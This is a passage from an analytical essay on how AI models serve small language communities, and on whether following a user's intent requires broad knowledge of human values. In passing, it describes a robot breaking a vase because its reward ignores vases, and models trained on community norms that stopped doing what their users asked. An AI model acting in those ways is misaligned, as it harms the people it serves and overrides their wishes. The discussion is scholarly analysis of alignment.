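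Other people can also build on open material. Massey University's *AI speaks English* reports that Surangika Ranathunga's team plans to release over 100,000 sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, which Sri Lanka's government could use to develop translation systems. Word lists for Dagbanli, a language with over three million speakers in Ghana and Togo, existed only in books and static PDFs. Diff's *Why Dagbanli Needs a Dictionary (And How We Built One with Wikidata)* (2026) explains that the makers of a new dictionary therefore chose Wikidata, an open database that volunteers can keep extending.

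Open data is also easier to check. Duncan and colleagues could document the faults in FLEURS because it is public. Te Hiku withholds its own test to protect the community's sovereignty, so outsiders can't examine it in the same way, and developers of general models can't freely use it to find out how badly their models handle elders' speech.

Supporters of community control can reply that publishing data doesn't guarantee good service. ChatGPT already writes fluent standard Māori, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), but Erena Mikaere, an adviser to the storage network, told RNZ that large models give untrue answers about the Māori world. The Waikato researchers found that the Māori text in one large public web collection was poor and often mislabelled. Developers therefore lack text that competent speakers have checked. A community that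 has such text can bargain over it, but loses much of that power if it publishes it without conditions.

Advocates of openness can answer that a community can bargain over its language data only if someone wants to buy it. Companies have some reason to negotiate over Māori, an official language of a rich country, but they may never make an offer to the 10,000 speakers of Hula. For a community that small, releasing a free dataset may be the only realistic way to get its language into a general model. Keeping regional speech out of training data could also help the standard form of a language displace it.

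The two sides may disagree less about everyday customs than it seems. Secrecy is a good reason to keep sacred knowledge offline, but hosts usually want guests to know customs such as what to bring to a funeral. The remaining objections are about consent and who benefits, and an agreement can address both. Ranathunga, for example, advocates open research but also objects to Sri Lankan data going to overseas systems that the country doesn't control.

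Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reports that the Māori language commission is the initial guardian of the word list behind a new Google Maps voice that pronounces Māori place names. This arrangement gives users better pronunciation while the commission keeps the list. Place names are an easy case, though, because they are already public.

Agreements are easier to enforce when an assistant retrieves documents than when it is trained on them. A community can remove a document from its server, and later answers will no longer draw on it. If a company has trained a model on that document, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model has learned. Taiuru's framework lets people withdraw their data from a system that is biased against Māori, but withdrawal has much less effect once the model has been trained.

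### From a tool to an assistant

These projects show that communities can collect translations, improve specialised translation and transcribe speech. Their papers don't test whether an assistant gets better at working out what a user wants. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Tetun for fine-tuning and evaluating language models, is closer to what an assistant does, but answering a medical question is different from working out what a user wants but hasn't said.

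Speech recognition could at least let people make requests aloud in their own language. If each word had an independent 10% chance of error, only 43% of eight-word requests would be transcribed correctly. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher. But even a perfect transcript would not change the assistant's assumptions about the user's customs.

The Waikato researchers tried to adapt a general model themselves by fine-tuning Llama 2 on Māori material that included machine-translated instructions and pairs of sentences from theses. When they asked it in Māori about the benefits of school, it began a plausible sentence and then kept repeating *momo* ("type"). The model is old, and much of its training data was makeshift, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could learn from text that Māori speakers had checked.

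Tulun's design may be the easiest to adapt. A community could maintain a list of customs instead of medical terms, and an assistant could consult it before answering. In CultureLens, models usually followed a norm when the prompt stated it along with the country, so an assistant would probably use a relevant entry if it had one. Finding the entry may be harder, because Tulun searches its glossary for words that appear in the text. Someone who asks what to take to a neighbour's house on Saturday may not mention that there has been a death, and the search could then miss the entry on mourning customs.

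## Does worse service show that following intent requires broad knowledge of values?

An assistant that consults a community's list of mourning customs can tell a guest to bring cash without any information about why the family cares. Whether such a list is enough matters to a wider dispute about how much a machine must know about human values before it can do what one person wants. Poor service for small communities looks like evidence in that dispute. The argument runs as follows:

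1. An assistant can serve a user's intent only by inferring it, because requests leave so much unsaid.
2. To infer the intent, it needs a background of norms and values that people in the user's community share.
3. When it has little information about that background, as with low-resource cultures, it serves the user badly.
4. Intent alignment therefore requires broad knowledge of human values.
5. Intent alignment is therefore no easier than value alignment.

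*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) recommends a popular strategy, which is to have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as versatile as a person, aim to follow instructions. This would avoid the hard problem of specifying human values precisely and stably. If the argument above is sound, that problem returns as soon as the system has to work out what an instruction means.

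Steps 1 to 3 could be true even if steps 4 and 5 are false. Step 4 goes from knowledge of one community's norms and values to broad knowledge of human values. Step 5 depends on the assumption that this knowledge is the hard part of value alignment.

### Implied terms

The idea that requests rest on a shared background has sources in philosophy and in contract law. Gabriel considers several things an AI system could align with, beginning with literal instructions. Following these can go wrong, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. A system that follows intentions would do better, but Gabriel gives two reasons why it may also need a robust grasp of preferences and values. Responding to an intention can take knowledge of things that are independent of it, and some requests refer to values directly, such as "do what is best for everyone". Gabriel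 says only that a system "may" need this grasp, and doesn't claim that aligning a system with intentions is as hard as aligning it with values.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective, which its developer specifies, to a contract. A complete contract would state what follows from every action in every circumstance, and in practice people can hardly ever write one. Law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, when a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side expects a delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, though the promise mentions neither case.

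Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. The worker would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job, face criticism or feel guilty after breaking it, so the contract has an implied term about vases.

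The parties to a contract can leave things out because each can predict how their community would fill the gaps. A Lumasaba speaker who makes a brief request relies on the same expectation, but an assistant may fill the gaps as some other community would. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a related cause of misalignment, in which people hold wrong beliefs about a system and so expect it to behave differently from how it does. For example, users who overestimate an assistant's knowledge of local funerals will leave out details it needs.

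This is good evidence that inferring intent takes a shared background, but weaker evidence that a system must have broad knowledge of values in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explicitly reject the idea of building one community's norms and values into a machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want a machine that can learn to read a community's norms, "whatever its content", which is a different requirement from already knowing a lot about them.

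### Misreading what someone believes

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, offer a formal result about background knowledge. They study systems that watch what people do and infer what they want. The usual method assumes that people see the world as it is and act sensibly on what they see. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things together:

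P(R, B | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, B) × P(R, B).

R stands for what the person values, and B for the person's own picture of how the world works. If a system ignores B, the resulting difference in performance can't exceed

γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)².

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards relative to earlier ones. D, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures the greatest mismatch between what would happen after an action and what the person thinks would happen. The limit is 90 × R_max × D when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 × R_max × D when γ is 0.99, so a misreading can do far more harm when the distant future matters.

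A limit of this kind describes the worst possible case, so the actual outcome may be better. It also stops being informative at fairly low values of D. With γ at 0.9, no two courses of action can differ by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the formula adds nothing once D exceeds about 0.22.

The simulations are easier to interpret. In the story behind them, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach through a building. The building is unlocked, but she believes it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A system that ignores her beliefs confidently concludes that she prefers fast food, while one that considers what she might believe gets her preference right, helped by another route on which she could reach the place she preferred.

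Rane and colleagues also showed such routes to 100 people. When the traveller didn't know about the shortcuts and preferred the place that was harder to reach, 70% identified the preference correctly. In the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% did. Across the four scenarios, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the system that modelled beliefs and at 0.76 with those of the other system. Four scenarios are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference.

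These results show that a system that misjudges what people know can misjudge what they want. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for government aid because they have never heard of it, which doesn't mean they don't want the money. The numbered argument, however, depends on the reverse, that not knowing people's values leads a system to misread their intentions. In the mazes, the system's mistake starts with what Alice believes about the city, so the results support the need for background knowledge but don't show that this knowledge must be about values.

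### Trying and succeeding

The most direct objection is that the argument misunderstands intent alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with a person H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares such a system to a human assistant trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. That assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind it. Under this definition, more knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

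By this definition, an assistant that advises a mourner to bring a casserole can be perfectly aligned, and step 4 is false. Kenton and colleagues similarly list uneven performance across languages and dialects among the important issues separate from misalignment.

A defender of the argument can reply that the narrow definition only reclassifies the problem, since the mourner still gets bad advice. Christiano gives practical reasons for the definition: the problems it leaves out seem much less urgent and probably need different methods. He also accepts that a broader definition would be defensible. The narrow definition makes sense for someone worried about powerful systems that work against people, since a well-meaning assistant that knows little about funerals is not much of a threat. But that definition doesn't help someone who wants to know what good service requires.

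Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, doubts that the boundary is always deep or easy to draw. In one example, a system tries to make money on the stock market but is wrong about which shares will rise. Most people would call this incompetence, but given the system's false beliefs, its designers would be better off if it tried to lose money. In one sense, then, it is trying to do something they don't want.

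It is similarly hard to tell why an assistant answers everyone according to the majority's customs. It may be trying to help each user but have poor information, or it may just be producing the most common answer. One way to tell is to supply the missing information. In *The Culture Within*, models usually followed a true norm once the prompt stated both the norm and the country, which suggests that they had lacked information. But the models that Miao and colleagues tested often had the relevant facts and didn't use them, so more knowledge wouldn't fix that failure.

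It is unclear whether today's models try to do anything. Kenton and colleagues point out that researchers have no mathematical account of what it means for an AI system to have an intention, and that asking the system wouldn't settle the matter because its answer might not be trustworthy. Christiano adds that the concept may not apply to a system too weak to recognise or communicate with the person it serves. The small model that answered questions in Igbo by repeating one phrase comes close to being that weak.

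The objection defeats the argument as a claim about alignment in Christiano's sense, but not as a claim about competence. An assistant could still need broad knowledge of values to succeed in doing what users want.

### Local facts or values

Even that weaker claim may confuse values with local facts. In the funeral example, both communities may care about comforting the bereaved and sharing the cost of a death, but one does this with an envelope and the other with a cooked dish. An assistant could not infer which one a particular family expects just from understanding the value of comfort.

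*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that even if people could specify their intentions precisely, a system would still need an accurate model of its circumstances. "Don't offend the family" is a clear enough aim, but the assistant fails because it doesn't know what offends them.

Much of the evidence of poor service fits this objection. The riddles that models failed often required knowing the name of a sweet or a museum. Some failures did not involve customs, such as an agent's mistakes with shopping orders from speakers of African American Vernacular English. The third premise therefore groups together failures with different causes, and only some of these failures could show that a model needs knowledge of values.

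The reply is that lists of facts run out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the story of the vase to show this:

- The worker can't move all the boxes before the deadline without knocking the vase over.
- The boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase.
- The vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery.

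A rule against breaking vases is wrong in the second case and gives too little guidance in the others. The worker has to judge what matters most to these people. The same problem can arise with funerals, for example when a mourner who can't travel asks an assistant whether to send money by phone. A list entry such as "guests bring cash" doesn't settle this, because the important thing might be the sum, the written record of gifts, or the visit itself. An assistant with information about the gift's purpose could give a better answer.

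That information is still local, and in a sense still factual, since an anthropologist could write down that a community cares more about the visit than the money. A contrast between practices (what people do) and priorities (what they care about and how much) is therefore better than one between facts and values. The reply shows that some requests require knowledge of priorities.

Worse service doesn't show how many requests require broad knowledge of values, or that this knowledge has to take the form of a general theory of what people value. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a worker predicts what the community would punish or criticise. They regard learning to predict this as a separate research problem from learning individual preferences. A system might make these predictions by comparing a new case with many old ones, much as a lawyer can often predict a court's decision without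 agreeing with its philosophy.

### Knowing a norm and adopting it

Broad knowledge of values also doesn't guarantee value alignment. A swindler who preys on grieving families may know their customs well, and a good interpreter can explain a custom they reject. A system could likewise predict what any community would approve of without aims that match anyone's values. If following intent requires only this knowledge, it doesn't require value alignment.

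Value alignment also requires choosing whose values to adopt, which more knowledge can't settle. Gabriel argues that data about what people do and believe can't by itself show what they ought to do, because people can be wrong. Developers would still have to decide which people a system should learn from, and whether to leave out those who behave unethically. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that human values aren't a single, unchanging target, and that improving one kind of alignment can make another worse. An assistant that follows one person's intent leaves most of these decisions to that person. This is a strong reason to think intent alignment is easier, even if it takes just as much knowledge.

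Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a possible reply. The worker avoids the vase because breaking it would have bad consequences for the worker, including shame or guilt. A machine that predicted the community's disapproval but gave it no weight would break the vase anyway. They therefore suggest that developers penalize a system whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful. The idea resembles Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose view people use to judge their own conduct. Such a system would have adopted the community's norms to some degree, not just learned about them.

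In most cases, though, a system that aims to do what the user wants already has enough reason to respect the norm. People who hire someone to move boxes usually don't want their vases broken. The two designs differ when a user wants something the community disapproves of. One example is the CultureLens host who wanted guests to keep their shoes on. Models trained to correct false norms mostly stopped recommending what such hosts asked for. Adopting a community's norms can therefore make an assistant worse at following intent.

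Value alignment can also protect people other than the user. If someone asks for help hiding funeral gifts from a sister who is entitled to half of them, a value-aligned assistant has a reason of its own to refuse, while one that only follows intent does not. This difference is why many people want value alignment as well as intent-following, and it counts against treating the two as equally demanding.

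### An assistant that can ask

An assistant may not need much prior knowledge of values if it treats its view of the user's wishes as a guess. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes a person likes them, but the person prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted and apples were its best guess. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "trying to do what the person wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be trying to get oranges, which the person in fact wants.

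On Carlsmith's account of the *de dicto* reading, the system needs something like a hypothesis about what the person wants, and acts on it. Sharing the person's tastes would not be enough. It isn't necessary either, since nobody expects a cleaning robot or a financial manager to know a client's politics or preferences in romantic partners. The system can also check its hypothesis by asking.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* describes a planner by Mechergui and Sreedharan that looks for goals a user has probably forgotten to state. It then makes a plan that achieves everything the user wants with as few questions as possible. Similarly, the parties to a contract sometimes leave a term open on purpose and agree to settle it when they know more.

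Defenders of the argument can answer that deciding when to ask also takes knowledge of values. Christiano says an assistant should weigh how much the decision matters to the person, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be, and he accepts that the assistant can get this wrong. How much a decision matters to someone and how much a question annoys them both depend on what they care about.

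The rule for asking shows how much of this knowledge an assistant needs. In the funeral example, the penalty for asking a question is 25 points and the estimated chance of being wrong is 20%, so the assistant should ask if a wrong answer would do more than 25 / 0.20 = 125 points of harm. The table gives the threshold for other levels of confidence.

| Model's estimate of its chance of being wrong | Harm above which it should ask |
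|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
| 20% | 125 |
| 5% | 500 |
| 1% | 2,500 |

The assistant only needs to judge whether the harm exceeds the threshold, which requires much less than a full account of the user's values. Rough rules would often be enough, since mistakes about death, health, children, money or religion are serious almost everywhere. But they would miss some local cases, such as a sacred vase that looks ordinary.

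Overconfidence makes the problem worse. A model that estimates a 1% chance of error will ask the user only if it recognises that a mistake would be a disaster. Models tend to be overconfident about communities they have read little about, so judging which mistakes are serious may matter most where they have the least information. The user can't always help, because a guest who doesn't know a custom may not know how badly a mistake would offend.

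Gabriel raises speed as a different limit. A system that works much faster than people can't wait for them to direct every step, so it would have to make sound decisions by default. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans that people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. A fast system may reach the gaps before the person has thought about them. An agent organising a funeral could face dozens of choices within a minute about food, seating and the order of speakers. It could collect its questions and ask them together, but only if it recognised which choices the family would want to make. Speed matters less for ordinary advice because the user has to read the answer before acting on it.

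An assistant that asks users therefore doesn't need most of the knowledge of values that step 4 calls for. It still needs some sense of which mistakes are serious and which decisions people want to make themselves.

### One user and all users

Following one person's request doesn't require knowing about every community. Villagers who have never left home can usually understand what a neighbour wants, even if they know little about what people value elsewhere. Large language models have processed more text about human values than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still serve some communities badly. If broad knowledge mattered most, the models should understand the neighbour's request better than the villagers do.

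The argument confuses what an assistant needs to know to serve one user with what it needs to know to serve everyone. Poor service for small communities supports the claim that serving a particular user takes knowledge of that user's local background. It follows that a single system serving everyone needs knowledge of all those backgrounds, but not that every user's assistant needs the same broad body of knowledge.

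To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that every assistant needs 1,000 pieces of common background knowledge and that each of 7,000 communities adds 100 of its own. An assistant for one user would need 1,100 pieces, while a system for everyone would need 1,000 + 7,000 × 100 = 701,000.

Such a system wouldn't have to use all the pieces at once, because retrieval or add-on modules could supply the 100 relevant to each request. It would still have to work out which community a user belongs to, which takes some knowledge of many communities, and it would need both sets for users with ties to two of them. A tool that one community builds for itself avoids most of these problems.

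Most technical work on alignment considers a single person and a single system, which Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) call the "one-to-one" case in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They argue that this focus leaves out important questions about the "one-to-many" case. They want systems to follow principles that the people affected would widely endorse. One proposal is to combine everyone's preferences using methods like those used to study voting. Another is to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

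Serving users one at a time is much easier than acting on shared principles, which would require settling disagreements between people. An assistant can tell one family to bring cash and another to bring food without deciding which custom is better. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work showing that standard ways of combining preferences can break basic rules of consistency, a problem an assistant largely avoids by serving one user at a time.

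The separation isn't complete, because one person's request can involve several communities. A couple from different backgrounds may want a wedding that offends neither family, which requires knowledge of both cultures and some idea of how to balance them. Gabriel's example of a request to "do what is best for everyone" would require understanding and balancing the values of even more people. But the couple can make the hard choices themselves if the assistant points them out.

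Step 4 is therefore plausible for a single system that serves the whole world, if "broad knowledge of human values" means knowledge of many local practices and priorities. The evidence gives little reason to believe it for an assistant that serves one person or one village. Step 5 doesn't follow in either case.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Existing evidence doesn't show how much knowledge of priorities adds to knowledge of practices. To find out, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could prepare four versions of the same model for one community:

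- one with no extra material
- one trained on descriptions of what people do, with no reasons given
- one trained on descriptions of what people care about, with no customs mentioned
- one trained on both.

Priorities are often easy to guess from practices, so independent readers would have to check that neither set of texts can be guessed from the other. The models must also start with almost no information about the community. An invented community would guarantee this, but a real one would make the results more relevant to actual users. The people making the requests would write down what they wanted before seeing any answers, so the score would measure how well the answers served their intent rather than agreement with a custom.

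The quantity of interest is

benefit of values = score with both − score with practices alone.

The two explanations predict different benefits for some requests and the same benefit for others.

| Type of request | If practices are enough | If knowledge of values is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A listed custom settles the answer | No benefit | Little or no benefit |
| The situation is new, such as a funeral by video call | No benefit | A clear benefit |
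| A mistake could be trivial or grave | Equally good decisions about when to ask | Better decisions with both |

Two additions would test the rest of the argument. A fifth version of the model could learn the community's practices along with the values of 50 other communities. If it did as well in new situations as the version trained on local values, broad knowledge would substitute for local knowledge. Researchers could also include users who reject a custom, to see whether training on a community's values makes the model press those values on people who don't share them.

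CultureLens comes closest to this design because its prompts varied values and norms separately. Adding a value to a prompt that already had the country and the norm changed the share of fitting answers by +0.6 points for Llama, −1.3 for Gemma and +2.6 for Qwen. These small changes are unreliable because the prompts with values covered only some of the scenes.

This result belongs in the first row of the table, even though it looks like evidence that practices are enough. The norm in the prompt stated the correct behaviour, and the models nearly always followed it, so adding a value could hardly improve the results. The values also depended on the norms, because a language model chose them from a standard list in psychology to match each norm. Human raters agreed less about whether a scene reflected its value (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the records in general (0.78).

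The models probably had some information about national values even when the prompt contained none. The researchers compared the models' internal states for 43 countries with answers to the World Values Survey. Countries with similar survey answers tended to produce similar internal states, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52. The experiment therefore needs a community the models have never read about.

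In the maze study, Rane and colleagues combined two states of knowledge with two preferences, so they could separate the effects of what a traveller believed from those of what the traveller wanted. That structure is right for this question, but they didn't vary how much the observing system knew about people's values. Neither study included situations that a list of customs doesn't cover, where the two explanations make different predictions.
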